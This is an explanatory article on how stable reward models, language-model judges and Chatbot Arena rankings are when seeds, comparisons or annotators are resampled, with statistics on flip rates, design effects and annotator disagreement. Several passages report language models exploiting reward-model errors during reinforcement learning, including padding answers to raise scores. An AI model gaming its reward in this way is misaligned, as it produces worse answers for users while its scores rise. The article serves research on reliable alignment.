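# The stability of reward models and preference judges when annotators and data are resampled

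## What does it mean for a reward model or judge to be stable?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's response a numerical score estimating how much people would like it. Developers train it on comparisons, which are recorded judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

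A reward model is stable to the extent that its scores and choices would stay the same if the comparisons had been sampled differently, if other annotators (or the same ones on another day) had judged them, or if training had started from a different random point. Language models that act as judges and leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes can also be more or less stable, because both turn a finite set of judgments into an estimate. A stable reward model can still be inaccurate, since it may make the same mistake every time its developers retrain it.

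### From comparisons to scores

Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

Reward-model training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

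P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Put another way, the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

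over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one. A one-point lead for the preferred response costs 0.31, and a one-point lead for the wrong response costs 1.31. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, changes none of the predicted probabilities. The data therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first response is better.

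This matters for stability because two reward models can give very different raw scores and still agree on every comparison. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports ten reward models, trained on the same data, whose scores for the same response had a variance of between 3 and 14. Some of that spread may come from constants that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt, which cancel when two responses to that prompt are compared. To address this problem, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. They point out that the median or minimum score across several reward models would be meaningless without it.

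### How developers use the scores

The simplest use is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by maximizing

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. Zhao derives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves these new probabilities unchanged.

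At the ideal solution, an error of size Δ in the reward gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by e^(Δ/β). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives this factor for the case where annotators' working conditions have biased their labels. With β at 0.1, which is within the range Eisenstein and colleagues tried, an error of 0.2 shifts the odds about sevenfold. Best-of-n stays closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence from it of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. Either method, if pushed far enough, can lead to overoptimization, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

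### Judges and rankings

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to score a response or choose the better of two. Lambert's book treats it as a variant of the reward model, under the name generative reward modeling. The judge needs no comparison dataset of its own, but its verdict can still vary between runs because language models usually sample their output. The verdict also depends on which model the evaluator picked and how they worded the instructions.

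A preference ranking applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fit one score per language model, so that the log-odds of one model beating another equal the difference between their scores. Again, only differences matter, so they set one model's score to zero to fix the others. A model's rank is one plus the number of models with higher scores, so a small change in scores can reorder models that are close together. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person on average.

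### What can be drawn again

Resampling means drawing some input to an estimate again and repeating the estimate. When collecting new data would cost too much, statisticians use the bootstrap, which resamples the data they already have. Anglin (2026) describes the procedure in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. From n observations, one draws n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the statistic on this new sample. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results estimates how much the statistic would vary from one real sample to the next. This takes little compute for a leaderboard, but for a large reward model it would require about a thousand training runs, so researchers tend to do only a few.

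Six ingredients can vary, and each gives a different stability question.

| Drawn again | Held fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | All the data | How much of the result is an accident of training? |
| Comparisons | The way of collecting them | Would another dataset of the same size give the same scores? |
| Prompts | The annotators or judge | Does the result hold for other requests? |
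| Annotators | The prompts and responses | Would other people have expressed the same preferences? |
| One annotator's answer on another day | The person and the pair | Does this person have a settled preference? |
| A judge's sampled output | The judge, its instructions and the pair | Would the same judge reach the same verdict again? |

A reward model's overall score can be much more stable than its score in a single category. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds and found a spread of about 0.011 in its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, but 0.072 in one category. Seeds can also vary in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.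 A new fine-tuning seed kept the same pretrained model, while a new pretraining seed changed both the model's initial weights and the sample of text it learned from.

The choice of annotators can affect results more than whatever is being tested. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that language models had added to sentences. Dropping one of the three could change which model came first, and one model ranged from first place to last.

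Studies less often ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days with their earlier answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. That test was small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed for even this kind of check.

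For judges, the equivalent test is to run the same request again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this 50 times on 29 questions with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and attributed 44.7% of the variance in their scores to randomness in the judge's output. Both models are old by now, so the figure is more useful as an example of the method than as an estimate for current judges.

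Passing one of these tests is no evidence of passing another. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this by simulating three judge models that score 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of the same model and wording had a reliability coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 once Kishore also counted the choice of model and wording as sources of error. The largest source was disagreement between models about which texts were better, which rerunning one model cannot reveal.

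Stability when the input is reworded is separate from stability under resampling. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines "preference instability" as a reversal of the reward model's ordering after a change that preserves the meaning and leaves the human ordering intact. In one of its tests, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and a reassuring line to the worse one. This tests a single trained model on two versions of a text, with no retraining or new human judgments. A reward model could come out identical from every retraining and still reverse its ordering each time those lines are added. Kishore's wordings are different because they change the judge's instructions and leave the text being judged alone.

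### Four measures of change

Researchers often report the standard deviation of a reward model's accuracy over several draws. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. A small standard deviation is limited evidence of stability, because models with the same accuracy can disagree about individual comparisons. Two reward models that are each right 70% of the time never disagree if they are wrong about the same comparisons, but they disagree on 60% of comparisons if they are wrong about entirely different ones.

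The flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the verdict reverses between two draws. If a verdict goes one way with probability p, two independent draws will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8 and 48% when p is 0.6. Ignoring ties, the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would expect if people chose their favored response four times out of five.

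When a prompt has more than two responses, rank correlation compares how two reward models order all of them. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Top-choice agreement is the share of prompts on which both models pick the same response out of n, which is 1/n by chance. It is the most relevant measure for best-of-n, because the user sees only the top-ranked response.

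The same reward models can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. For mid-sized reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But two of these models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 16 only 39% of the time. All four measures are safer than the variance of raw scores because they don't depend on the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

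### Idiosyncratic and shared error

All four compare one draw with another, so they detect only idiosyncratic error, the part of a score's error that changes when developers retrain the model on a new draw. They can't detect shared error, the part common to every model trained in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the distinction into a formula. Let the error of model j be c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all J models and the uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. Then

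variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement between models = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Averaging reduces the idiosyncratic error u but not the shared error c, which has no effect on how much the models disagree. For five models with Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the shared error. The error of their average has a variance of 0.2 if there is no shared error and 1.2 if Var(c) = 1. The two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting shared error requires an outside measure of quality or assumptions about how the errors arise.

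*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used RewardBench, a set of response pairs labeled with the better response, as such a measure. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average pairwise correlation of 0.42, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges. Kishore deliberately built a shared error into the simulation by adding a bonus for longer texts. Neither the reliability figures nor good agreement with human raters revealed the error. Kishore found it only by checking whether the gap between judge and human scores grew with length.

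Whether reward models share an error depends on what is resampled. Suppose a group of annotators has an unusually strong preference for long answers. Every reward model trained on their comparisons will inherit that preference, so retraining with new seeds will not reveal it, but using a new group of annotators might. If people in general have the same preference, new annotators will not reveal it either.

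### A worked example: sixty wins in a hundred

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry gap between them is log(60/40) = 0.41. If the comparisons are independent, its standard error is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81. This corresponds to a 50% to 69% chance that A wins a comparison, so A looks better, but only barely.

Now suppose ten annotators supplied ten comparisons each. Some like A's style and others do not, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information than ten verdicts from ten people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between annotators. For illustration, this example uses ρ = 0.3, which would mean that individual annotators' rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points around the average of 60%. Kopteva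 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured".

Anglin gives the standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. With B comparisons per annotator, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + ρ(B − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7.

The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, from 0.20 to 0.39. The hundred comparisons give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for A's chance of winning now runs from 41% to 76%, so B may well be the better chatbot. Even this interval is slightly too narrow with only ten annotators, and Anglin's simulations support a further adjustment for such a small number.

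More data will help much only if it comes from new annotators. Another 900 comparisons from the same ten annotators would lower the standard error from 0.39 to 0.36, and no number of comparisons from those ten would get it below 0.35. The same 900 from 90 new annotators would lower it to 0.12. *Two Emojis of Difference* reports this kind of limit in real ratings. With three annotators, no number of sentences could reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8, whereas 27 annotators could reach it with the 290 sentences already collected.

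A bootstrap has the same problem if it resamples the wrong unit. In the example, resampling single comparisons would give a standard error of about 0.20, while a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole annotators with all their comparisons, would give one close to 0.39. Anglin also tests a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples annotators and then resamples each one's judgments. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, and with a small correction for extreme proportions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, against 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. When each person supplied only about three texts, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

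Grouping judgments by the wrong unit can also leave standard errors too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) allowed for correlation among votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena data and found that the standard errors barely changed, which is unsurprising because prompts rarely repeat on that site. The result does not cover correlation among votes by the same person. The correction is large when a language model rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item were worth between one and two independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's (2024) finding that standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated sampling of the same item.

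A standard error for a reward model, a judge or a ranking therefore means little unless we know which unit was resampled. In the example, the standard error of 0.20 measures how much the result would vary if the same ten people judged another hundred pairs, provided their tastes did not differ. Most readers want to know whether other people would also prefer A, and the standard error for that question is 0.39.

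## How far apart are reward models trained from the same data or a fresh draw of it?

Training a reward model twice on the same comparisons usually produces two models with almost the same accuracy, but they order between a tenth and a fifth of response pairs differently. They also often pick different responses as the best of 16. Researchers know much less about what happens when the comparisons change, because most experiments keep them fixed.

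### New seeds, same comparisons

The most detailed measurement is from 2023, when Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from T5, a model that is now very old. For each task, they trained 25 reward models on the same data at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and the other of replies from a digital assistant.

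Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely depended on the seed. The largest models averaged 71.4% on the summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the assistant's replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The researchers then had the reward models choose among new summaries written by a language model. Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary this often:

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
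|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

With two summaries, the disagreement rate is the flip rate, which was 22% for reward models with different pretraining seeds and 14% for those with a shared seed. Reward models agree less often as the list grows because the best few of many summaries tend to have similar scores, so a small difference between models can change which summary scores highest.

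The flip rate also gives a rough idea of how closely the scores are related. If the two models' scores for a prompt follow a joint normal distribution, and the models agree on a share a of pairs, the correlation between their scores is

ρ = sin(π(a − ½)).

The correlation between reward models is 0.77 when their pretraining seeds differ and 0.90 when they share one. Even with a shared seed, 43% of the time two models choose different summaries from the same 16. Many of these disagreements may be between summaries of similar quality. Other reward models still scored the chosen summary well above an average one, though lower than the model that had chosen it did.

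Because each new pretraining seed changed both the text and the initial weights, it isn't clear which of them caused the larger disagreement. Developers who retrain a reward model usually start from the same pretrained language model, so the column for a shared pretraining seed is closer to what they would see.

The fine-tuning seed mattered more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, agreement on the best of 16 summaries fell from 70% to 57% between models that shared a pretraining seed, and from 45% to 40% between models that didn't. The gap between shared and different pretraining seeds also narrowed on the assistant task, where agreement fell from 62% to 55% for shared seeds and rose from 41% to 44% for different ones. Three sizes of one old model are too few to predict how current reward models behave, but these results give no reason to expect that scale alone removes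 the disagreement.

### Flip rates in a newer model

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide a more recent figure in *Poolwise*. They fine-tuned reward models from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. After losing the weights of some of these models, they retrained them with the logged configuration. The retrained models agreed with the originals on 81% to 85% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, a flip rate of 15% to 19%.

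A flip rate of 17% can arise in very different ways. Every pair might have a favored order that about 91% of retrained models reproduce, or a third of the pairs might be ordered at random while the rest never change. The second case would matter less to a developer, provided the two responses in each randomly ordered pair are equally good. To distinguish the cases, researchers would need to retrain several times and count the flips for each pair.

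The retraining flip rate is also a useful baseline for comparing training methods. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models on correct ratings and others on altered ratings, in which they shuffled the average rating of each pair between prompts but kept the difference within each pair. The two sets of models ordered 16% of pairs differently, which is no more than two runs of one method did, so that figure alone is not evidence that the altered ratings had an effect. Altering the ratings did lower accuracy, from 68.1% to 66.4%, but it took an average over five seeds to measure this.

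Their study also shows a case in which the arbitrary constant for each prompt does matter. Developers sometimes filter training data by keeping the responses that a reward model scores highest in a pool covering many prompts. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores can move all of its responses into or out of the selected set, so two reward models could agree on every comparison between responses to the same prompt and still produce different filtered datasets. When the researchers kept the top 30% of a pool, the models trained on correct and altered ratings differed in 27% to 34% of the responses they selected.

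### What a benchmark average hides

The five-seed test in *ActiveUltraFeedback* included a control that most such tests lack. As well as retraining with five different seeds, the researchers trained five times with the same seed. Runs with one seed can still differ slightly, for example because several processors add rounded numbers in a different order. The standard deviations on RewardBench 2, where scores run from 0 to 1, were:

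| Category | Five different seeds | Same seed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Math | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Average of the six | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Hardware effects therefore account for only about 1% of the variance on Ties, the category that tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality. Nearly all the rest comes from what the seed controls, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data.

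The average is steadier than any single category because gains in one category partly offset losses in another. If the six categories varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.016, somewhat more than the 0.011 in the table. For a developer who cares mainly about safety, the safety standard deviation of 0.036 is more relevant.

Repeating a run with the same seed can give false confidence. The researchers used seed 42 for their repeated runs, which scored 0.546 above the untrained model on safety, with very little variation. The average gain over the five different seeds was 0.453. Someone who always used seed 42 would get the higher figure and might attribute it to the dataset.

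The paper treats a difference of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. That threshold looks too low for comparing single runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.011, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.016 (√2 × 0.011). Two runs of an identical setup would then differ by 0.02 or more about one time in five.

### Ten heads on one backbone

The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* share almost all their weights, although the paper calls them "independently trained". The researchers first trained one reward model, built on Google's small language model Gemma-2B, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model, added nine new output layers, or heads, beside the original one, and trained only the ten heads. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the language model's internal representation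 of a response into a score. The ten heads have 20,480 weights in total, while the frozen language model they share has around two billion.

The heads also learned from the same comparisons in the same order, because each training step passed one batch through the backbone and updated all ten heads. The only difference between them was their starting weights. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to limited data, but the experiment did not resample the data.

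Because the backbone is frozen, the heads can weight features of a response differently but can't learn to detect different features, as ten fully retrained models could. In that respect, the experiment probably understates how much reward models differ.

In another respect, this experiment may overstate the disagreement. With the backbone frozen, fitting a head is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Heads with different starting weights should therefore reach the same final weights if trained for long enough, unless several sets of weights fit the data equally well. These heads were trained for only half a pass over the data, at a low learning rate, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights.

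The researchers checked whether the heads differed only by a constant. They measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, where any constant cancels, and found that it also varied substantially from head to head. This rules out constants as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the heads would choose different responses. If one head's scores are exactly double another's, for example, the gaps differ even though both heads make the same choices. A flip rate would directly measure how often their choices differ.

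### New comparisons

All of these experiments kept the comparisons fixed, so they don't measure how much a reward model depends on which comparisons were collected. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize language models against reward models from one half, and scored the results with reward models from the other half.

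Early in training, the scores from the reward models used for training agreed closely with those from the held-out reward models. Later, the held-out models gave lower scores. Bai and colleagues concluded that the language models had begun to exploit errors in the reward models they were trained against. They also found that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The experiment shows that some errors depend on the sample of comparisons or on the training run, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Separating the two would require training a second reward model on the same half with a new seed. Training on halves also exaggerates the effect of sampling, because in standard statistical theory the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Models trained on half the data should therefore have about twice the variance of models trained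 on full-sized datasets.

Other features of the design have the opposite effect. Both halves came from the same data collection, and the reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this shared pretraining data limited the models' diversity and may have hidden some of the exploitation. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because both sets of reward models may fail in the same way.

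A more recent experiment, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, redrew part of the dataset. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and an algorithm chose two of the answers for a judge to compare. The researchers reran this selection with five seeds and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The standard deviation of the average RewardBench 2 score was 0.025 when the algorithm chose pairs partly at random and 0.011 when it used a fixed rule. Changing only the training seed on a fixed dataset also gave 0.011.

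Five runs are too few to establish that a new random selection of pairs adds more variation than a new seed. A 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed results runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That gives 0.015 to 0.072 for the random selection and 0.007 to 0.032 for the fixed rule, so the two standard deviations could be equal. The difference on Ties between new seeds and a repeated seed is large enough that it remains after allowing for this uncertainty. The prompts, candidate answers and judge's scores also stayed the same throughout, whereas a real second dataset would change all of them.

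Several other recent papers retrain reward models on different data but for other purposes:

- *ResponseRank* (2025) varies the size of the training set. On one benchmark, its best method matched the final score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer comparisons. That measures how performance grows with more data, not how much two datasets of equal size differ.
- *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains on comparisons selected as "robust". The resulting reward model worked better in RLHF than one trained on the full dataset, which suggests that the full dataset contains noisy labels. A selected subset is not a random sample, though.
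- *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models on each dataset and finds that they rank new responses in distinct ways. But it fits them jointly to reproduce the split in annotators' votes, so they are meant to differ.
- *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains 54 reward models, with three seeds for each setup. The data differ between setups because some models learn from comparisons about helpfulness, some from comparisons about harmlessness and some from both.

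The evidence here is one 2022 experiment with separate random samples and one partial redraw from 2026. There may be others, but retraining on a new sample is not yet a routine check, unlike retraining with a new seed.

For a fuller test, researchers could draw, say, five random samples of comparisons, all the same size, and train five reward models with different seeds on each. This would take 25 models, as many as Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task and model size. Differences between models trained on the same sample would measure the effect of the seed, and any additional differences between models trained on different samples would measure the effect of the comparisons. Researchers could report flip rates and top-choice agreement on new responses as well as accuracy. They could also keep the same pairs and have new annotators label them.

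Without a test that collects the training data again, published intervals can look more complete than they are. For one of their experiments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a careful bootstrap that resampled both the test prompts and the five training seeds 2,000 times. The training data stayed the same each time, so the intervals leave out any variation from collecting new data.

Classical statistics gives a rough idea of how large the missing variation could be. Suppose a frozen language model supplies d features and a linear head learns from N comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and N is much larger than d, the variance of the predicted score gap for a typical pair is about

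d / (N × p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. With 2,048 features, 50,000 comparisons and p(1 − p) of 0.2, the variance is about 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.45. Consider a pair with a true gap of 0.5, which means annotators prefer the better response 62% of the time. Two heads trained on separate datasets would then order this pair differently about 23% of the time. If the true gap were 2, they would almost never disagree. The calculation covers the head alone, and in ordinary reward-model training new comparisons would change the backbone too.

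### Why models that agree on held-out data can diverge elsewhere

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their results to underspecification, a term from D'Amour and colleagues (2022). A training procedure is underspecified when the models it produces perform reliably on held-out data from the same source as the training data but vary in how they perform on data from elsewhere. Unlike the arbitrary constant for each prompt, underspecification can change which of two responses to a prompt a reward model prefers, though mainly for kinds of response that the comparisons did not cover.

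A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model scores a response as

a × relevance + b × length,

and that in every comparison the better response leads by the same amount on both features. The data can then determine a + b but not a or b separately. If a + b is 2, a model with weights of 2 and 0 makes exactly the same predictions as one with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. No held-out comparison from the same source will tell them apart.

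Suppose a language model then learns to pad its answers, and produces one that is 1 point less relevant and 3 points longer than before. The reward model with weights of 2 and 0 scores this answer 2 points lower than the old one, which implies a 12% chance that an annotator would prefer it. The other reward model scores it 4 points higher, which implies a 98% chance. The two reward models were equally accurate on the original data, but optimizing against them would lead to very different language models.

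Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so comparisons contain some information about a and b separately, though perhaps very little. If the two features vary by similar amounts and have a correlation of 0.95 across pairs, the variance of the estimate of a − b is (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 39, times that of a + b. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes both estimates more precise but leaves this ratio unchanged. Comparisons between short, relevant answers and long, padded ones would help much more.

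The example also suggests why seeds matter. Training starts from random values of a and b and quickly corrects their sum, because errors in it raise the loss. The difference between them has little effect on the loss, so it can stay close to its starting value. Pretraining could matter for a related reason, because it shapes which features of a text the model represents most clearly. Reward models that share a pretrained language model begin with the same features, which would explain why they agree more often. Zhao notes more generally that comparisons do not fully determine the reward outside the range of the data.

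Equally accurate reward models can disagree about individual comparisons even on familiar data, so the similar accuracies that Eisenstein and colleagues report are weaker evidence for this explanation than they may seem. A direct test would compare the reward models' flip rate on held-out comparisons with their flip rate on new kinds of response. Two other results support the explanation. Disagreement between the reward models grew as reinforcement learning changed the language model, and *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that even best-of-n favors outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

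Reward models can also make the same mistake on unfamiliar responses. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher, although the researchers considered it worse. People had written both answers, but the reward models had been trained only on text generated by language models. The researchers suggest that this may be why the models failed so badly. Reward models trained on new comparisons might well make the same mistake if those comparisons also contained only text from language models.

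## How often do annotators disagree with each other and with themselves?

Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs in one large preference dataset and 39% in another. People also change their own answers about a fifth to a third of the time when researchers give them the same difficult choice twice. The implications for a reward model depend on why people disagree, and researchers have three competing explanations.

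### Disagreement between annotators

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets whose developers had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. They used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including some the developers had left out of the public version because annotators disagreed too much.

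Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference stronger than slight, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side considered their choice significantly better. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

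These percentages depend on how many people judge each pair. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of choosing the better response, a group of two will disagree on 18% of pairs, a group of three on 27%, and a group of four on 34%. Part of the gap between the datasets may therefore come from the number of annotators. HelpSteer2's scoring could also contribute, because two responses with the same score count as a tie.

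To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read diverging pairs. They developed ten categories from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of them then labeled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
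| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people might reasonably differ over which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes.

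Many of the percentages could be off by ten points or more because the samples are so small. A bigger limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and collected no new judgments, so they can't tell whether someone who chose the 53-word answer has a lasting preference for short answers or chose it almost at random.

Training annotators does not remove disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares how two groups labeled the same 209 pairs of responses. One group was highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same label (first better, second better or equal) 70% of the time. They made opposite choices on only 4.5% of pairs, or about nine, so most mismatches involved one group calling a tie. With ties left out, agreement rose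 to 77% and opposite choices to 6.5%. Without a second trained group labeling the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from training and how much from ordinary variation.

Yan and colleagues also tested an automated annotator built mainly on GPT-4, now a very old model. It agreed with the experts on 64% of pairs and with the external annotators on 44%. The paper compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the human groups, but the two figures come from different samples, because the team chose 85 pairs for the AI test, focusing on those where the human groups disagreed. The result suggests that the AI sided with the experts more often than with the external annotators on contested pairs, but not that it was less reliable than people overall.

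### How reward models score divided pairs

If annotators split evenly between two responses, a Bradley-Terry model that fit their choices perfectly would give both the same score. To test whether reward models come close to this, Zhang and colleagues trained several based on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, and measured the score gap between the two responses in 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

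One of these models was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in both directions. The researchers describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, but this model's average for diverging pairs was about halfway between its averages for ties and agreed pairs.

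The size of the gap also doesn't help identify pairs on which people disagree. For the Bradley-Terry models, a randomly chosen sharply divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For two larger public reward models on MultiPref, the figures were 40% and 49%. A language-model judge on that dataset named a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

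Reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response did better. The best versions ranked a divided pair as more divisive than another pair 58% to 65% of the time, so the text contains some clues about which pairs will divide people. This counts against all disagreement being uniform random error, though annotators might also make more random errors on hard-to-judge pairs.

### Disagreement within one annotator

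*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the small study in which people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, also recorded how strong each preference was. Participants stuck with 74% of the responses they had first called much better, but only 59% of those they had called slightly better. The 59% is based on 17 of 29 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Because of this difference, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference.

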